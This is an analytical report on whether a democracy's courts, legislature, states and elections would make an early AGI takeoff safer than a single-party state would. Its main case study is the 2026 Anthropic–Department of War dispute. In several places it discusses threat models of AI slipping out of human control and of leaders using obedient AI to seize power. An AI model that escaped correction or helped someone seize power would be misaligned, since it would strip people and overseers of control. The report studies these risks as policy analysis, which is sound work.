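# Would a democracy's political institutions make an early AGI takeoff less dangerous than a single-party state's?

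## The question and the dangers being compared

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and politicians, company heads and forecasters have argued for several years that it matters a great deal which country builds it first. That argument depends on the assumption that a government that must face voters, judges and reporters would do less damage with AGI than one that answers only to its own party. The assumption may well be right, but people state it far more often than they defend it, and it combines several claims, some of which could be true and others false.

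### Terms

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) borrows a tighter definition of AGI than the one above. It requires performance in at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it, to superintelligence, and "early" takeoff means the first months or years. The same paper argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological development in less than a decade.

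A democracy is a state whose rulers can lose office in contested elections and must obey the courts and legislature and respect civil rights. In a single-party state, one party holds power, by law or in practice, and no rival can replace it through elections. Under personalist rule, one leader, rather than a party or army as a whole, controls appointments, policy and the security forces.

The difference between single-party rule and personalist rule matters greatly for this question, though people often treat them as the same. The head of a ruling party may depend on senior colleagues who can refuse him things or remove him. A personalist ruler has filled those posts with people who depend on him. Personalist rule can also develop inside a democracy, if an elected leader gains the same control over appointments and the security forces while elections continue. China is a single-party state,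 but what the party can be expected to prevent also depends on how personalist its rule has become under Xi Jinping.

### Four dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody chose and people can no longer correct or stop them. This can happen even if the government means well. The risk depends on whether the developers know what they are doing, whether somebody can halt a project that looks unsafe, and whether news of early accidents gets out.

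Even if an AI works as intended, a person or small group could use it to seize power in their own country. The AI would follow their instructions and replace the soldiers, police and officials whose help a coup used to require.

States can go to war because one of them is pulling ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that its author labels work in progress, considers what outsiders might do if they feared that the first AGI project would rule the world. They might steal the model weights (the trained numbers that make up the system), take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or launch physical strikes.

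The slow danger is that bad rule gets locked in, meaning that an arrangement of power becomes practically impossible to reverse. Forethought roughly quantifies part of this danger by counting how many people have a say. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Headcounts are a crude measure because they ignore how much say each person really has.

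A state can do well on one of these dangers and badly on another. A party that can order any laboratory to stop might conceivably be good at stopping a rogue AI, but the same power makes its rule hard to undo. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own population, and that a foreigner worried about attack should ask instead whether the state is aggressive. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* considers human flourishing, misalignment (AI that ends up with the wrong goals) and war separately.

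### The April 2025 thread

In April 2025, Tomás B. posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and USG is the United States government.) Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, assumed for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked why an outsider should expect the American one to be better.

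One commenter answered that America is a democracy, so "a lot can change every four years", and that the population could give its government feedback during the early years of takeoff. The commenter thought that if AGI upended ordinary people's incomes, American politics would probably change by more than a switch of ruling party. The state might even pay everyone a basic income and keep only the vocabulary of capitalism, much as China after Mao kept the vocabulary of socialism. On this view, the United States gets a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future is fixed, and China might not get any.

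That argument is mostly about lock-in. It is quite a good one because it doesn't depend on American leaders being wise or kind, but it does assume that takeoff lasts long enough for an election to take place. It also applies more directly to American citizens than to anyone else, since a Nigerian, for example, votes in neither country. Another participant complained that people who call a Chinese AGI worse rarely say "worse for who".

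Another reply pointed instead to the press, the judiciary, voters and nonprofit groups, and feared that the world would hear less about early warnings from China, citing the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Someone else replied that the top laboratories publish little in any country. Several people doubted that these American institutions still worked as intended. One wrote that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but that the present one was deliberately eroding the limits on its own power. A commenter who knew some Chinese political theory objected to treating China as an arbitrary tyranny, arguing that the party has factions and in principle must answer to the masses.

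These forum comments are weak evidence, and some contain factual errors that other commenters caught. The thread is useful because it shows people disagreeing without noticing that they had different dangers in mind. One participant did notice, and guessed that a Chinese AGI would serve the party and so be less likely to kill everyone, but that its owners might do worse things with it. The same participant guessed that an American AGI would itself be more dangerous, but that its owners would be under more control.

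Some of the argument was about culture rather than institutions. A commenter cited Christian Welzel's 2011 study of survey data from 87 countries, which found a gap between Asian and Western support for personal autonomy and liberal democracy. The gap disappeared when Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge. If that result holds, it is a reason to compare institutions rather than national character.

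The most radical objection was that differences between political systems don't matter. One commenter described a line with a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein close together at one end and a superintelligence far away at the other. The commenter argued that differences between human political systems are almost negligible compared with that gap, and that neither the *Federalist Papers* nor the *Communist Manifesto* offers any guidance on it. Accidents of culture and individual psychology could matter more. A related objection was that institutions matter but would break, because whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, including the institutions meant to check its power.

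Both comments are persuasive about late takeoff but weaker about its beginning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of the hardest decisions to reverse come before any superintelligence can help with them. Forethought also argues that if the first project gains an overwhelming lead, the people running it will at some point choose what happens next, including whether to hand power back. Who those people are, and who can still overrule them, depends on the institutions already in place. So the objection narrows the question to early takeoff but doesn't eliminate it.

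### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

The best-known case for wanting a democracy to win came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* has a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote him as a leading voice of what they call the dominance doctrine. The reasoning is that once AI can do AI research, whoever is ahead will improve faster and the gap will keep widening. The leader would then use that advantage to build weapons and defences that no rival can match, and could easily disarm the rest of the world.

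Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of months might be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. He proposed that once America was clearly going to win the race, it would offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits on proliferation and common safety norms. *Against Aschenbrenner* replied that a story like this helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Amadori and colleagues raise a problem closer to this report's question. They say it is unclear whether a state that won such a race could remain internally stable.

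Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, partly agrees with Aschenbrenner but worries much more about the winner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI came second, followed by other non-democratic states with large data centres and then the AI companies themselves. He ranked democracies so high because their safeguards rely on repression requiring many people, and AI tools need very few. He added that some of those safeguards are already eroding. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely and subject autonomous weapons to heavy scrutiny.

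By June, Amodei was warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could give someone enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". He doubted that AI could be safely entrusted entirely to governments or entirely to companies. He also wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, though only if this did not let Beijing overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

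Amodei has a commercial interest in some of this, since export controls hold back his Chinese competitors, and his claims about China have drawn fair criticism. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Which capabilities would China lead in, by how much, and for how long? And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh advantages in manufacturing, energy and alliances, why assume that Washington would still control it? Amodei's essays make a better case about the danger at home, because they explain how the harm would come about. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but machines might not.

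### Who holds the systems now, and how fast they change

In the United States, private companies train the most capable systems. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. They operate under US law, but little of it is specific to frontier AI. Amodei's June essay mentions transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an executive order that moves the federal government slightly towards a larger role.

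China's AI developers are companies too. DeepSeek, for example, is an offshoot of a hedge fund. These companies work under party supervision, but it is hard to determine how that supervision operates inside a particular firm. A commenter in the 2025 thread claimed, without citing a source, that Chinese companies have political officers in their management who report up a chain to Xi and can call in the secret police.

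Private control may not last in either country. Forethought expects a government to watch any company that is becoming extremely powerful, and to take it over by force if necessary. The American starting point is therefore best seen as private companies that the state watches and could take over, and it is unclear who would be in charge a year into takeoff.

The usual measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, which estimates the length of task an AI system can complete on its own, counted in the time a skilled human would need. Amadori and colleagues (2025) cited METR's figure that this length doubles every seven months, which is now out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at about four months for a stricter version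 of the measure. METR now treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can say with much confidence what the best systems would score.

Estimates of America's AI lead over China vary a lot. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the lead of American frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to roughly two or three while Washington was tightening its export controls. Alberto, however, thinks China is too far behind for a pause to endanger the American lead. Some of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. A Chinese model can come close to an American one in ordinary use while China lags in the hardware needed to run millions of copies. Amodei puts China several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity.

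### One state first, the other some months later

A commenter on the 2025 thread pointed out that hardly anyone ever faces the choice suggested by its title, between an American AGI and a Chinese one. The realistic options look more like "AGI in the US, and in China 6–12 months later" and "AGI in the US, and in China 3–6 months later".

How much those months matter depends on whether a lead compounds. At METR's 89-day doubling time, a three-month lead is worth about one doubling of task length, and a one-year lead about four. If AI also speeds up the rest of science tenfold, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says is likely, three months would bring two and a half years of ordinary technological progress. That could tempt the leader to act or frighten the follower. Asia Society doubts this picture because AI development has no finish line and rivals can copy what works. It notes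 that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would win by reaching AGI a year or two before China and then standing by while it catches up.

So unless the leading country uses its head start to stop everyone else, both countries' institutions would matter. American courts and elections would affect what Washington does while it is ahead, and the Chinese party's internal discipline would affect what Beijing does before and after it catches up. Either country could lose control of an AI, and the restraints on its political leaders could fail. The risk of war may be highest before Beijing catches up, while one side has a capability that the other fears and lacks.

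Even if the democracy is safer, racing to build AGI first could cancel its advantage. A commenter in the thread supposed, purely for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if America builds AGI and 22 per cent if China does. That difference matters, but if racing makes American developers careless enough to add more than seven points to their own figure, America's risk will exceed China's, and China will still get AGI a few months later.

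## Checks and balances: who can say no to the holder of an AGI

Checks and balances are powers that let one part of a state block, investigate or punish another. They matter for early takeoff because they can work between elections and don't depend on the leader's decency. If a president, or the head of an AI company, wants to use a very capable system to read the private messages of everyone in the country, stopping them takes four steps, each of which can fail.

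1. Someone outside the leader's circle finds out. Secrecy rules can prevent this, and so can running the system on computers that only the leader's staff may inspect.
2. That person or body has a legal power to object, such as a vote, a veto or the right to sue. Sometimes nobody has one, because lawmakers never imagined the use and so never banned it.
3. The objection arrives in time. A judge can order a government to pay compensation but can't easily reverse a seizure of power or get back a stolen copy of a model.
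4. The leader and his subordinates obey. Courts have no troops of their own, and replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove people who might refuse an illegal order.

If each of the four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 41 per cent of the time. With three independent objectors, each with that chance of success, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because one secrecy order can keep a legislature, a court and a newspaper all uninformed. Still, the calculation shows why people who design constitutions want several objectors.

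### Madison's argument and Tsebelis's arithmetic

James Madison made the classic case for checks and balances in early 1788, in newspaper essays defending the draft US Constitution. In *Federalist* 47 he called the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". In *Federalist* 48 he argued that written limits on each office, which he dismissed as "parchment barriers", would not be enough. *Federalist* 49 and 50 reject asking the public to settle disputes between the branches through special conventions, partly because doing so would inflame party passions. In *Federalist* 51 he wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and proposed giving the people in each office both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others.

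Congress's motive to check the president is weaker today than its means. Many members of Congress defend their party rather than the institution Madison expected them to defend, as the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). A legislature whose majority owes its seats to the president has little reason to stop him, even though it has the power to.

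In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed before policy can change. Suppose AI safety rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the state must approve every training run), and current law stands at 2. A Senate whose ideal is 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, because everything in that range is closer to 6 than current law is. A House whose ideal is 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6. If both must agree, only changes between 2 and 6 can pass. If a president must also agree, one whose ideal is 2.5 narrows that range to between 2 and 3, and one whose ideal is 1 blocks every stricter rule.

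Adding a veto player whose ideal is 5 would change nothing, because 5 lies between the ideals of the House and the Senate. So disagreement among the players matters as well as their number. The theory also applies outside democracies, where a ruling committee counts as a veto player if its members can refuse the leader in practice.

Veto players who can stop a law allowing mass surveillance can also stop an emergency rule against an unsafe AI. They protect the current policy, which during a takeoff will have been written for much weaker systems. If a president can change policy by order, they also protect that order, because Congress needs a new law to reverse it and the president can veto that law.

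### Anthropic and the Department of War

The fullest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with it in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

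Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those bans. It couldn't read the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. If officers had quietly broken the terms, the company might never have known, so it was already a weak check on the military.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

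Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry. Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

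Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off Claude that same day. The justification came later, in a four-page memorandum from Under Secretary Emil Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

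Congress had built checks into the law that Hegseth used. He had to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available, and explain his decision to congressional committees. The department's regulations also required its under secretary for intelligence to prepare a risk assessment. Judge Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered a milder measure, and the government conceded procedural errors. Hegseth did write to the committees, but he described no alternatives. The checks did not slow him down, roughly as Madison would have predicted, because only his own subordinates were in a position to apply them.

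### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco and in Washington. It needed two cases because Hegseth had designated the company under two statutes. The Washington case concerns the one from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation before her on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at saboteurs. Anthropic also argued that the president had violated the separation of powers because he had no authority to order every agency to drop a supplier, but Lin thought it had offered too little support for that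 claim. She therefore rejected the claim closest to Madison's argument and relied largely on ordinary rights to speech and a fair procedure.

Lin noted that the government had complied with the first injunction for more than five months. Its lawyers also backed away in court from the broadest version of the boycott. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they accepted that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

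The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company was a fairly contained risk, while suspending the designation would mean judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. After a hearing in May, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

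Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the statute before them didn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

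Lin and Katsas differed partly over what the department had to fear. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't tamper with a model it had already delivered, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Katsas was thinking about what the company might build into a model before delivery. That worry has some basis, because nobody can yet inspect a large model and be sure what it will do. But the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the government trusted Anthropic, and officials had stopped trusting the company after a public argument.

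Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two bans in Lin's account.

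The courts checked the executive to a limited extent. They struck down the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the department may still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their military work. Anthropic waited 27 days for temporary relief and six months for a final judgment in San Francisco. The Washington case took 200 days to decide, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double twice at METR's rate of one doubling every 89 days.

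The courts did not settle whether the US military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing. Lin repeatedly said that the department could choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei, a rival with an obvious interest, told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The department lost a good product and some time because Anthropic refused. The refusal also prompted a somewhat useful public debate about the two uses, but it did not lead to a rule against either.

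Hegseth's main complaint was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces fight. He has a point. A company answers to its owners, and it would be strange for a democracy to let suppliers set military policy. But Anthropic had offered to help the department move to a different supplier, so it was refusing to take part, not trying to control the military. Congress is the body that could set limits with democratic authority. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine what limits govern military AI and how the department deals with its suppliers (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

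The cost of objecting also matters, because it affects who objects next. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. Anthropic could afford to fight, but a smaller developer might well have signed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

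### State laws and the attempts to override them

Madison thought that dividing power between the states and the national government gave citizens a "double security". The states have moved first on AI policy. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. WilmerHale notes that New York has since copied it in the RAISE Act, and Illinois in SB 315. California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed instead that private bodies approved by the state should certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits.

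These measures are checks on companies. They help most by giving outsiders information they would otherwise lack, such as reports of accidents, but a duty to report an accident doesn't let a state official halt a training run. A state also can't regulate what the federal government does with AI, so SB 53 would not have helped in the argument over Claude.

These checks are also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about six times between those dates.

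Federal politicians have tried to override the states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, with supporters warning that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate struck it out that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or a judge to agree.

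Congress now looks unlikely to pre-empt state law, which means overriding it with federal law. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to prohibit pre-emption. The law firm WilmerHale thinks broad pre-emption is improbable now that the November midterms have given Democrats both houses. The system worked much as Madison hoped. One chamber rejected what the other had passed, and state officials had their own reasons to defend state powers.

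The same veto players who saved the state laws may also keep a national safety law from passing. According to the National Law Review, most federal AI safety bills would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and until January 2029 Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The review warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, although 66 per cent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation.

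How bad that is depends partly on whether an emergency needs legislation. The executive can act quickly without it, as agencies did in February when they dropped Claude within hours. A president with good evidence that a model was dangerous could probably act against it about as fast, if an existing statute covered the case, and the courts could review the order afterwards. Later review is reasonable for an order to stop a dangerous AI, because a mistaken pause can be reversed, but it is a poor safeguard against a leader using an AI to take power, because a court may not get a second chance. Good rules would therefore make it easy for one official to stop a powerful system but hard for one official to use it against his opponents.

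### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost in Washington, its representative signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

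The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). He promised to name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

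On paper, the accord checks companies. An outside auditor might learn things that the public and Congress would not. But the signatories can ignore that auditor without breaking the law, and the accord gives no citizen, state or court a new right to make them listen. Nobody can yet point to a release the accord has delayed or a system it has changed, though two months is not long for an auditor to get started.

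The accord does nothing to restrain the president, and it could increase his influence over the developers, because Clayton works for Trump. If a company's good standing depends on the White House, its managers may be more reluctant to refuse a government request, especially after seeing what happened to Anthropic. An accord backed by a statute, with an overseer the president couldn't dismiss, would restrain him more.

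### Would the checks survive a national emergency or a state takeover?

A sceptic can say that American courts are least useful when AGI would make them most necessary, because judges defer to the executive on national security. The Washington case supports this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and that she and Katsas doubted the court could second-guess Hegseth. Their reasoning would apply even more strongly to a system that was more capable and harder to understand. Judges who can't understand an AI have to rely on someone else's account of the danger, which will usually be the government's.

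There are two decent replies. The first is that American judges have ruled against presidents in wartime. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he gave the mills back. The second is that the D.C. Circuit has corrected itself. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and he thinks a rehearing for Anthropic is likely.

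Courts have a mixed record of checking the executive. In 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the army's word that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and it took decades to show how much the government had withheld. Courts seem able to stop an executive that claims a power Congress never gave it, but they are much less dependable when a statute arguably grants the power and the facts are secret. That makes the wording of emergency and procurement laws important now, before anyone needs to rely on them in an early AGI takeoff.

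A state takeover of AI development could weaken the checks on the executive. Much of what restrained the executive in 2026 depended on Anthropic being a separate company, with its own lawyers, its own copies of the emails, its own right to speak and enough money to wait for a court ruling. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it. If the government nationalised the laboratories or merged them into one secret project, their staff would all work in the same chain of command.

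Engineers inside a national AGI project would probably have less legal protection too. As Judge Lin explained, the Constitution lets the government restrict its own employees' speech in ways it couldn't restrict the public's. She declined to apply that weaker standard to Anthropic because the government had used its sovereign power against the company rather than simply ending a contract. A project engineer who objected to a surveillance order would be much closer to an ordinary government employee, and could lose their security clearance.

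Supporters of a national project can answer that Congress would control its budget and could install inspectors with access to everything, which no private laboratory has to accept. That could be better than the present arrangement, in which the company couldn't see what its customer was doing and the customer could find another supplier. Any improvement would depend on Congress writing those powers into law before the project started, and on members being willing to use them against a president of their own party.

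Keeping AI private doesn't guarantee a check on the government either. When several developers can do the job, as in 2026, the government can respond to one company's refusal by turning to another. If one developer pulled far ahead, its refusal would constrain the government, but officials would then have a much stronger reason to carry out Hegseth's other threat and compel it to supply the system.

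## Elections: whether the prospect of losing office restrains leaders in time

Voters can remove a leader without proving that he broke any law, but they have to wait for a scheduled election. Judges and legislators can object to a leader at any time, though they may then take months to decide. The commenter on the 2025 LessWrong thread who wrote that "a lot can change every four years" was relying on voters' power to remove leaders and assuming that takeoff would leave enough time to use it.

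### Removal, good behaviour and insurance

Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls a politician accountable to voters when the politician is understood to be acting on their behalf and they can reward or punish the politician for the result. Elections can hold politicians accountable by selection, when voters replace a bad leader with a better one, or by sanctioning, when a leader behaves well for fear of losing office. Fearon thinks selection better describes real elections, because voters see too little of what politicians do to punish them consistently but can, to some extent, tell good candidates from bad ones.

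Elections are slow to select good leaders, though. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who watch an incumbent's performance and decide whether to replace him. Some politicians always make an effort, while others are opportunists who may not. Good conduct is always possible in the long run, but where incentives work badly, the opportunists never fully behave and voters depend on replacing them. Suppose half of all candidates are opportunists, and voters always spot and replace one after a single term. The chance of having an opportunist in office falls from 50 per cent to 25 after one election and 12.5 after two. A two-year takeoff would contain at most one presidential election.

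Sanctioning works sooner, because a leader can worry about the next election long before it happens. Decent evidence for this comes from Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011), who used audits of Brazilian towns to show that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors who couldn't. That result is discouraging about the current American president, Donald Trump, because the Constitution bars him from winning a third term. Voters can still punish his party, and he may care about that, but he has less to fear from them than a leader who can run again.

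Sanctioning also works only if the next election counts. If a leader successfully uses AGI to seize power, voters get no later chance to punish him. Fear of voters should therefore deter careless safety policy, or a surveillance programme that might leak, much more than it deters a coup.

The prospect of losing office can also push leaders in the wrong direction. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, show that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials but may lead them to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. During a takeoff, a pandering government might focus on electricity bills, which voters notice, instead of a danger that only a few engineers have seen.

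The third effect is that leaders who expect to lose office one day may want rules that bind their successors. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties accept defeat because they expect a fair chance of winning later. Mark Ramseyer (1994) applied similar reasoning to courts. Politicians who expect to spend time in opposition leave judges independent because they will want the protection themselves, while a party that expects to keep winning, as Japan's Liberal Democrats did for decades, controls its judges more closely. Tom Ginsburg called this motive "insurance" in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). He compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea, and found the strongest constitutional court in South Korea, where no party could be confident of winning.

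Insurance may be the most useful of these effects for AGI because it works before anything has gone wrong. A president who thinks an opponent will control the government's AI systems in three years has a selfish reason to want inspectors, access logs and limits on domestic use. But he loses that reason if he thinks the same systems will keep his side in power.

### How much AI could change between two elections

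The US holds federal elections every two years and presidential elections every four. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years and about 4,100-fold in four. With the older seven-month doubling time, it grows about 11-fold in two years and about 116-fold in four.

| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
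|---|---|---|
| Election day to the new Congress (2 months) | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Between federal elections (2 years) | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| One presidential term (4 years) | 116-fold | about 4,100-fold |
| Between Chinese party congresses (5 years) | about 380-fold | about 33,000-fold |

At the faster rate, AI systems would go from doing 16 hours of work on their own to doing about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, in two years. Voters would then be judging a government on its handling of a technology very different from the one they had in mind when they last voted.

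However, how hard a president is to remove depends on soldiers, money, communications and many people's willingness to obey, and nobody has estimated a doubling time for these. A president whose AI can complete tasks 64 times longer doesn't become 64 times harder to remove.

The trend may not hold either. It could slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or money, or it could speed up. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), METR reported in November that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that meant a doubling every two months, AI would change as much between two federal elections as the last column shows for a whole presidential term. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence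 that METR found most informative.

### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, American voters took control of both houses of Congress from Trump's party. Democrats flipped Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. They won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with Mississippi and Alaska still undecided, and probably more than 250 of the 435 House seats, according to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026). The morning after the election, Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that the Associated Press estimated about 255 House seats for the party. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought it might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House.

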